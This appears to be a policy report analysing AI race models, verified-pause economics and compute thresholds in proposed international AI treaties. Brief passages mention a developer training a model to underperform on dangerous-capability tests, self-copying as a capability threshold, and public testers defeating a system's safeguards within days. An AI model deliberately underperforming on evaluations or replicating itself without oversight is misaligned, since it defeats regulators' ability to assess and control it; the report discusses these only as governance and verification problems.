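*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster that hurts everyone. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team doesn't care who wins.

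The table applies their formulas to two teams that each get a random capability between 0 and 1.5.

| Chance of disaster | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Teams are more careful when losing matters less to them, regardless of what they know. Learning about capabilities usually makes them less careful, because a weak team learns that it has to cut corners and a strong one may learn that a rival is close behind. Adding competitors usually increases the danger too. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the 25 percent figure rises to 70 percent.

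When both teams' capabilities are public, the race is slightly more dangerous at an enmity of 1, but slightly safer at an enmity of 0.5, than when each team knows only its own capability.

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023). They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut corners on safety if they find they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in a highly decisive race, so in other races public knowledge of capabilities reduces the danger.

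Cold War cases illustrate the model. In the late 1950s, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile program, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had four. The space race began differently, when the 1957 launch of the satellite Sputnik showed everyone that the Soviets were slightly ahead. A race followed both when one side misjudged a large gap and when both sides could see a small one. But each combination of gap size and information has only one historical case, so the cases can't test the model.

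Inspectors who verified an AI pause would also tell each country how close its rival was. If the pause collapsed and a small lead were enough to win, that knowledge could make the renewed race more dangerous.

Narrowing the gap between rivals can make a race safer or more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that choose whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is somewhat behind and badly wants to beat its rival may risk deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand, and the danger falls if it catches up. A state that is far behind, or cares less about losing, tends to hold back, and the danger rises if it catches up. In the model, making a technology safer can also increase the overall danger, because rivals may then deploy versions they would otherwise have avoided. Countries that share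 safety research without limiting development could therefore lose some of the benefit.

### When fear is enough without a treaty

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when competitors would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, two firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

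If the risk of catastrophe is low, the only stable outcome is that both firms race. If it is high, racing is not stable and the firms can pace themselves, with the leader pausing until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels both outcomes are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Even an agreement without penalties might help there by changing those expectations.

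Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide progress for a while, because a firm that stops holding back can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might also apply to the United States and China. They add that restraint would be easier for players that cared about harm to society as well as their own profits, as governments presumably do.

### What a verified pause would have to cost

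*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement between two countries that can cheat. The leader and a follower six months behind both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either might attempt a breakout, secretly resuming development to gain a lead. The response window is the time the other country has to discover the breakout and restart its own program before it loses its position.

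In Gan's example, two countries each choose whether to develop AI or pause. Each gets a payoff of 1 for surviving, and they compete for strategic control worth another 4. They split control equally if they make the same choice, but if only one develops AI, it gets all the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one develops AI and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

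| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (*C*) | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country breaks out and its rival does not respond (*T*) | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (*R*) | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances (*S*) | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs put the countries in a prisoner's dilemma like the one between AI companies. Without monitoring, both countries race, even though each would prefer a joint pause.

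Suppose inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that they discover it too late is *e*^(−*mw*). A country that gets away with a breakout receives *T*. If inspectors catch it in time, its rival restarts and both receive *R*. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

*m* ≥ ln[(*T* − *R*) / (*C* − *R*)] / *w*

Monitoring also costs money. If each country pays *η* for every unit of *m*, it will refuse to pay more than it gains from a pause compared with a race, so

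*m* ≤ (*C* − *R*) / *η*

Gan sets *η* at 27. The logarithm in the first condition is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, and the upper limit in the second is 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, which is enough time. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a later breakout would be faster. The catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year, 6.89 months at month 18.9, and 5.74 months after two years. After month 18.9, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating.

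| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is workable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The pause never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart its program | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower does as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |

The figure of 31.8 is a limit of the model, because the pause lasts 36 months and by month 31.8 too little time remains for a breakout to succeed before the pause ends. Even when a pause is workable, the two countries might race, because a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too.

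### Why more equal rivals have less time

In Gan's model, the follower progresses through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning from the leader supplies 81 percent of its progress at first, but there is less left to learn as the follower catches up, so the last part of the gap takes a long time to close. A follower with more computing power of its own doesn't slow down in the same way.

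| Follower, six months behind in each case | Time to catch up at the start | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| Gets 61% from the leader | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| Gets 41% from the leader | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| Has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | 4.4 months | Never |

If the two countries are already equal in capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. The agreement can then work only if a small lead isn't worth much. Gan finds that if a six-month lead is decisive, no pause is workable at the baseline cost of monitoring. If a lead must reach 12 months to be decisive, the pause can last until month 12.4.

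Gan's result applies when a temporary lead is very valuable. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles as rough equals, but a few hidden missiles would not have won a war against a country that could still retaliate. Two equal AI powers could be in a similar position if secret progress brought only a small advantage.

A leader could gain time by restricting the follower's access to chips or keeping its own research secret. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months. But these measures might make the follower less willing to sign. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of 50 percent, a pause that preserves those shares is worth less to the follower and a breakout is more tempting. The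 last workable month then falls from 18.9 to 10.8.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyze a more generous approach, in which the leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard that gives up one kind of technology. When the rewards for being ahead are high, this prevents a race only if the gap between the two is intermediate.

### What changes when governments become more afraid

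Gan gives both countries the same estimate of the danger. Except for the first row, the figures in the next table are this report's calculations using Gan's formulas. They show what happens if a government raises its estimate of the chance that a race ends in catastrophe from 40 to 50 percent. The dates use Gan's estimates of how quickly the catch-up time falls.

| Who becomes more afraid | Critical window | Last workable month, roughly |
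|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.9 months | 19 |
| Both countries | 4.9 months | 28 |
| Only the leader | 6.9 months | 19 |
| Only the follower | 5.9 months | 23 |
| Only the leader, which then pays part of the follower's monitoring bill | 6.3 months | 22 |

If both countries become more afraid of catastrophe, the payoff from racing falls to 0.5 × 3 − 0.8, or 0.7. Each country now gains 1.8 from the pause instead of 1.5, so it will accept more monitoring. A breakout is also less tempting, because a country that gets caught ends up in a worse race. The logarithm falls to ln(2.5/1.8), or 0.329, and the upper limit on monitoring rises to 1.8/27, or 0.0667. The critical window is then 4.9 months.

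If only the leader becomes more afraid, the pause lasts no longer. The leader would pay for more monitoring, but the follower still gains only 1.5 and refuses to. The follower is also just as tempted to cheat, and its breakout, not the leader's, becomes easier over time. If only the follower becomes more afraid, keeping it honest takes less monitoring, but the leader now limits how much the two will pay. The critical window falls by about half as much as when both become more afraid.

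This resembles Underdal's law, although the model has only two great powers. The most that both countries will spend on monitoring is the lower of two amounts, just as the strictest limit in Underdal's account is the lowest of the parties' ceilings. The resemblance isn't evidence for the law, because Gan assumes that each country can refuse and that neither can pay or threaten the other. Side payments change the result. The two countries together gain 3.3 when only the leader is more afraid, and if the leader covers part of the follower's costs, the pause lasts a few months longer.

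A government is much easier to deter if it also fears its own secret program than if it fears only a race. The calculation raises only the danger of a race between two countries, so a government still thinks that a breakout by one country carries a 20 percent risk. If both governments also raise that estimate to 30 percent, the payoff from a successful breakout falls from 3.2 to 2.7, barely more than the 2.5 from cooperating, and the critical window shrinks to about 1.6 months.

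#### When a government is too afraid to respond

More fear of catastrophe helps an agreement only up to a point. The agreement depends on each country's threat to restart its program if the other cheats. In Gan's example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the threat is believable. As a race becomes more dangerous, restarting becomes less attractive. Once a government puts the chance of catastrophe in a race above about 53 percent, with the other numbers unchanged, it would rather let its rival win than join in. Extreme fear in one country is therefore enough to ruin the agreement, because the rival can cheat safely even if inspectors catch it.

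Gan finds the same problem in a scenario where a race begun at the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader's threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race easier to survive, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement is workable only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where the risk is 28 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but the countries gain so little from a pause that the agreement is workable for only a few days.

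Fudenberg and Koh found that high risk favors restraint. Their result differs from Gan's partly because a firm that is catching up adds no risk of its own, so a leading firm that fears catastrophe can safely wait for it. Their firms can also pause at any time, while a country in Gan's model that begins a breakout cannot stop. A real government could probably halt its program after inspectors exposed it, so Gan's model may exaggerate the problem. But a government that openly said it would never race again would still give up its main means of deterring a rival.

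### How far the assumptions can be trusted

Gan acknowledges having no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and different values would change the dates. The order of the payoffs is also open to dispute, because the model assumes that each country would gain by advancing while its rival paused. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is not in a country's own interest, because it increases several risks, makes rivals more likely to race, and may bring smaller benefits than it appears to. If they are right and governments come to agree, no government would be tempted to break out of an agreement, and the agreement would need little monitoring. But governments act on what they believe, and some clearly believe that leading in AI is worth a great deal.

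The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start and gets no response for the full 36 months overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The pause is therefore easier to sustain than it looks from the dates, unless a country could use a short lead to do lasting damage to its rival.

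Gan's model also makes the pause look easier than it would be by assuming that countries sign if cheating brings no gain on average. At the lowest level of monitoring that meets this condition, inspectors have only a 32 percent chance of discovering a breakout in time. Even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, a breakout at the start would succeed slightly more than half the time. Few governments would accept those odds when national survival is at stake.

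#### False alarms

Inspectors in the model never make mistakes. In practice, a new data center might look like a breakout, or a government might invent an accusation to leave the agreement. If there is a 10 percent chance that a false alarm restarts the race while both countries are complying, the value of cooperating falls from 2.5 to 2.35. By the same formulas, the critical window rises to almost 10 months, and the pause is workable only until about month 8. Even a small error rate could therefore shorten the agreement's life by more than half.

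Better equipment might reduce such errors. *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove how they have been used. Rivals would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the processor. They might design it together, or fit each chip with two processors, one from each side, that must agree. Inspectors could also test random samples. If a country slipped 1,000 altered chips into the supply and inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. Sampling would be useful against a large secret program but much less useful against a few altered chips, which Aarne and Petrie think might be enough to steal a model.

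#### The security cost of transparency

Gan counts the financial cost of monitoring but not the risk that it reveals secrets. He cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. For example, an inspector who learns where a country keeps its weapons may help an enemy attack them.

The test ban talks of the early 1960s had a similar problem. Underground nuclear tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union suspected that inspectors would spy and offered no more than three. The 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests, so it did not need inspections.

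Gan's example can be extended by supposing that letting inspectors in causes a country a security loss of 0.5, a third of what it gains from the pause. The country will then support less monitoring, the critical window rises to about 10.3 months, and the pause is workable only until about month 6. A loss of about 0.64 would make the pause unworkable from the start. The result is the same if only one country bears the loss, because the less willing country sets the limit on monitoring for both. If China considers outside access to its models much more dangerous than the United States does, its objection could therefore end the pause even if both countries fear a race equally.

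The more advanced a country's secret methods are, the more it has to lose by revealing them. The leading country may therefore want a pause for safety but resist the inspections that would make it work. Chips that can prove how they have been used might let a country reveal less about its training runs, which is another reason for governments to invest in them before talks begin.

### How worried governments are

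In the models, a government's fear is a known number, but nobody outside a government can measure it. Public statements are poor evidence because governments have reasons to misstate their fear. A government that seems calm may win more concessions from its rival in exchange for an agreement, while one that admits to extreme fear weakens its own threat to respond. Trump's dismissals of AI risk and Xi's calls for human control may therefore reflect bargaining or public image as much as belief.

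The July 2026 letter on pacing development is better evidence that people who build AI are worried, but governments will adopt their estimates only if officials believe them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes another difficulty: even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. Governments could have the same difficulty if they relied on different experts.

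History suggests that a government program can continue despite serious fears of catastrophe among its own scientists. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager describe how his colleagues on the American atomic bomb project showed that this was improbable, though some remained worried until the first test in 1945. The United States didn't know how far Germany had got and overestimated its progress. It pressed ahead partly because the fear of losing outweighed the fear of catastrophe. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

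Accidents and crises have sometimes led quickly to agreements. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a hotline and signed the limited test ban. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took five months to adopt a convention that requires countries to warn each other of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. A convention on nuclear power plant safety took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. These cases suggest that shocks produce warnings and hotlines sooner than limits on the dangerous activity. They are also the successes that people remember, and many frightening incidents led to no agreement.

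The AI incidents of 2026 fit this pattern so far, since the United States and China have agreed to create a warning channel but have published no limit on development. The technology outages before Trump's announcement of joint guardrails may have changed his view of the danger, or he may have wanted something to announce after a summit.

An incident can also make governments fear each other more. If a Chinese model helped someone attack an American power grid, officials in Washington might conclude that they had to stay further ahead of China. Armstrong and colleagues would call that greater enmity, which makes a race more dangerous. An accident caused by a country's own developers would be more likely to make its government doubt that it should be racing. Even then, officials might blame one careless company and tighten the rules only for it.

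A government's sacrifices are better evidence of its concerns than its statements are. The American government accepted some commercial harm when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. But that order restricted foreigners' access rather than training, so it suggests more concern about who could use American AI than about the dangers of a race.

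## Where the technical thresholds are set, and who can change them

Governments frightened enough to limit AI training would still have to agree on a numerical threshold. The threshold determines which companies have to stop, and progress in AI research can make it obsolete within a few years. So the power to change it later may matter as much as where it is first set.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

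Most treaty proposals set a threshold on the amount of compute used to train a model. A developer can estimate that amount in advance, so inspectors can stop a training run before it starts.

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do. Finke's examples are copying itself without human help and carrying out cyberattacks at a certain level. These abilities are much closer to what governments fear. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft from earlier sections, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would prefer to limit training this way, but they think nobody can confidently predict what a new model will do before training it.

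By then it may be too late. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting the model wouldn't reassure a rival, because its files are easy to copy and nobody could prove that no copies remained.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are also unreliable. Changing the prompts can significantly change a model's results, and testers can't foresee every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. A developer could also cheat by training a model to do badly on the tests. Results can become outdated too, because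 new prompting methods may make an old model perform much better.

Developers can also get around a compute threshold, for instance by using more computing power for inference, which means running the trained model. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training if the model answers in a single pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. None of the existing training thresholds the paper compares comes with obligations covering inference. Barnett thinks the gap may be manageable, because dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

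A developer can also distill a larger model or fine-tune an existing one. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Or the developer can split a training run among several small clusters. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, suits this approach because the machines exchange updates less often.

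The researcher Sara Hooker has called fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Many supporters would accept part of her criticism, since they treat the threshold as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A filter set too low leads to some unnecessary testing, while a ban at the same level would stop harmless models as well.

### National and international lines

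The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. The table below compares that figure with several thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed most of the international thresholds, including proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI.

| Where the line comes from | FLOP | What happens above it | Grok 4's compute, as a multiple of the line |
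|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | A global cap applies | 500,000 |
| Bilge, first line | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 5,000 |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Developers need a license | 500 |
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | Nobody may train | 500 |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | Tests decide whether training continues | 50 |
| Bilge, second line | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Nobody may train | 20 |
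| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developers must assess and reduce risks | 50 |
| California and New York | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish safety plans and report incidents | 5 |

The two American laws are California's SB 53, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Neither these laws nor the EU AI Act forbids training runs above its threshold. A ban at 10²⁴ is therefore much stricter than the state laws, and not only because its threshold is 100 times lower.

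A government can also change its own threshold without other countries' agreement. The EU leaves revisions to its AI Office, and President Biden's 2023 executive order left them to the Commerce Secretary. A threshold in a treaty can change only if rival countries agree to the change or have already agreed to let someone else decide.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty in which government AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold, revise it and choose how to calculate it. The institutes would test models above the threshold during training, and states would have to pause any model that the institutes considered unacceptably risky. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management.

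This would probably be easier to sign than a ban, because a leading developer could keep building models as long as they passed the tests. But the institutes would mostly be government bodies, and the recommendations include no voting rule for disputes between them. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about an American model, the two governments would probably have to decide.

### MIRI's draft agreement

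The draft by Scher and colleagues sets four thresholds. It gives the size of a chip cluster in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Line | Rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Developers must report a run and get approval | Models of this size have seemed harmless, and hobbyists wouldn't cross the line by accident |
| 10²³ FLOP of post-training | A ban on larger changes to existing models | Governments can't recall published models but can prevent big modifications |
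| 10²⁴ FLOP | A ban on larger training runs | Below the expected danger level for 2025 algorithms, with a margin for improvement |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents | Owners must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility | A smaller cluster would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |

Post-training is further training of a model after its main training run. The draft also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. People could keep using these models under the draft.

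For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and data and use only approved techniques. It would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could therefore block a run of this size by a company from the other. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because small clusters are hard to find. They consider data centers with 100,000 chips easy to locate, are unsure about those with 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. At half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about 73 days to reach the post-training limit. Someone could therefore break that limit with a small undeclared cluster, so it would be much harder to enforce than the ban on new training.

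One objection is that governments could wait and pause once the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably tell when that will be, and that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control inference as well as training. Critics may also worry that tracking chips and researchers would give governments tools for repression. Scher and colleagues concede the risk but think a private company with superintelligence would concentrate power far more, an argument that will persuade only people who already expect superintelligence.

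Critics who share MIRI's fears might find the draft too lenient. It lets existing chips keep running, so a country that broke the agreement could move quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the supply chain, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues kept the chips so that people could go on benefiting from existing AI. They describe their numbers as guesses. In 2025 they thought neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

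### Who has to stop at each line

Two countries may have to do very different things to comply with the same threshold. The next table applies four thresholds to Grok 4 and to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers have probably trained larger models since, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact figures.

| Line | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3 | Who has to change course |
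|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | Half the limit | Far below the limit | Nobody at signing |
| 10²⁶ | 5 times the limit | Below the limit | The leader |
| 10²⁵ | 50 times the limit | Below the limit | The leader |
| 10²⁴ | 500 times the limit | 3 times the limit | Both |

A limit of 10²⁷ would not have restricted these developers on the day of signing. But in 2024 Epoch found that the compute used in frontier training runs was growing four to five times a year, or doubling about every six months. At that rate, the limit would soon have restricted the leading developer.

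Training compute limits of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP would stop the leading country first. A country that is behind could keep scaling up until it reached the same limit, and by then its new models might be as good as the leader's. The United States would probably be the least willing to accept such a limit. It might sign only if it were very worried about catastrophe or got something in return.

The lowest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, would make developers in both countries shrink their training runs. American companies would have to cut theirs much more, but they would keep the models they already had, while Chinese developers would lose the chance to train models of the same size. China might therefore object to this limit even though its own runs would shrink less. But Scher and colleagues expect the United States to lose its technological lead under the agreement, so each government could believe it was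 giving up more than the other.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for limits below existing levels. The comparison is imperfect because the navies gave up ships they already had.

### How a fixed line becomes looser

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, after *t* years a training run of fixed size reaches a capability that would have needed *g*^*t* times as much compute at the start. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3 for *g*, while Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60.

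| Efficiency gain per year | Work done by the same compute after three years | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times as much | 5.7 years |
| 6 times | 216 times as much | 3.5 years |
| 60 times | 216,000 times as much | 1.5 years |

After three and a half years at the middle rate, a company that obeyed the ban could train a model roughly as capable as Grok 4. Governments would have to lower the limit to keep it equally strict. After three years, it would have to be about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP with a threefold yearly gain, or 4.6 × 10²¹ with a sixfold gain, which is below the level at which MIRI's draft starts monitoring.

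The limit on undeclared clusters would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to about 0.6 of an H100 at the slower rate and 0.07 at the faster one. MIRI's *Summary* puts the H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so at the faster rate inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers within three years.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. That was about two years of progress at once. Inspectors might have little warning of another such advance.

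For this reason the draft restricts training and also research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It is meant to leave narrow uses such as medical diagnosis alone. Even if the restrictions only reduced the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, a fixed threshold would become about 3.4 times looser in three years instead of 27 times. A limit on compute might also slow research by leaving less hardware for large experiments.

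### Who can change the line

Miotti and Wasil propose that the parties review their threshold at least once a year. The researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a fixed threshold becomes 6 times looser between annual meetings but only about 1.35 times looser between meetings two months apart. Getting every member of a large treaty to agree that often would be very difficult.

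MIRI's draft gives the decision to a smaller group, which closely matches the great-power account. A technical body proposes changes under the oversight of an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. Each council member has a veto. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Other countries can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but the council doesn't have to adopt their ideas.

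*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is an alternative version with the same training limits. Its council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected countries. If the council can't reach consensus on a change to the thresholds within 24 hours, a majority decides. The council could then tighten the limit against the wishes of the United States or China. But either country could leave the treaty if it lost a vote on something it considered vital, so both might still have a veto in practice.

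### When the limit should rise or end

Finke surveyed earlier treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and found none with a specific test for deciding whether it had served its purpose. The treaties mostly set rules for countries that want to leave early.

For AI, Finke considers several relaxation conditions, which would let governments raise a compute limit. Finke grades them on how accurately they track the danger, how easily governments can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before.

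Only progress in preparing for AI's risks gets a high grade for accuracy. A council of experts might judge that progress, or the parties might require a capable model that resists attempts to make it produce harmful output. Such a test is hard to design. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days.

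A fixed expiry date for the limit is easy to verify and has good precedent, but the date may arrive before AI is any safer. The parties could instead lift the limit after a period without serious AI incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the limit might then cause an incident on purpose, and good behavior by restricted models would be weak evidence that more powerful ones are safe. The parties could also lift the limit once a joint international AI project is created. If the condition named a country as an essential member, that country could keep the limit in force by refusing to join.

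Finke recommends a two-stage agreement. The limit on AI training would apply for five years while a new organization worked out conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before agreeing on any cuts. Finke's version would restrict training from the start, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

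#### Leaving early

A country could leave Finke's agreement on four months' notice if extraordinary events made it necessary. To choose this period, Finke imagined a country outside the agreement that had bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data center. No frontier data center has so far been built in less than about four months, so the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. In a sample of 86 international agreements, roughly 70 percent had longer notice periods.

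This reasoning depends on a limit near the size of current frontier runs, which require enormous data centers. But MIRI's limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 390 H100s could reach in a month at the speed assumed earlier. An outsider could probably install that many chips in well under four months.

MIRI's draft has no end date and requires 12 months' notice to withdraw. Before leaving, a country would have to disable or give up its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The two notice periods fit different plans for dealing with outsiders. Finke wants members to be able to stay ahead of outsiders, whereas Scher and colleagues want members to stop them with sanctions or, as a last resort, by force.

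A longer notice period also gives the other members more time to respond, as long as the departing country announces its exit instead of cheating. But a country that left because it felt threatened would be unlikely to surrender its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which the United States and China install switches that let either one permanently shut off the other's clusters.

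### What happens when the parties disagree

Under Finke's plan, the limit lapses after five years unless the parties renew it, so a country that wants weaker rules can refuse to renew unless the others accept them. Finke suggests that the treaty could name a smaller group of members whose agreement would be enough to renew the limit. Under MIRI's draft, the limit stays in force unless both the United States and China agree to relax it, so either country can block a weaker one.

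| Rule | Result if the parties disagree | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term, as Finke recommends | The limit ends | The least willing party |
| No end date, as in MIRI's draft | The number stays the same | The keenest party, until better algorithms weaken the limit |
| An emergency cut that lasts 30 days | The old limit returns | The least willing party |
| Automatic yearly cuts | The limit keeps falling | The keenest party |

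The second row is less favorable to the party keenest on strict limits than it looks, because that party can veto a formal increase but can't lower the limit alone. If efficiency triples each year and its rival rejects every cut, the limit will be 27 times looser in effect after three years.

Automatic cuts would reverse this advantage. An agreement could divide the limit by three every year unless both countries agreed to stop. If efficiency actually rose sixfold each year, the limit would still become eight times looser in three years, compared with 216 times looser without the cuts. The less willing country would see this before signing and might accept the schedule only with a higher starting limit or a shorter notice period.
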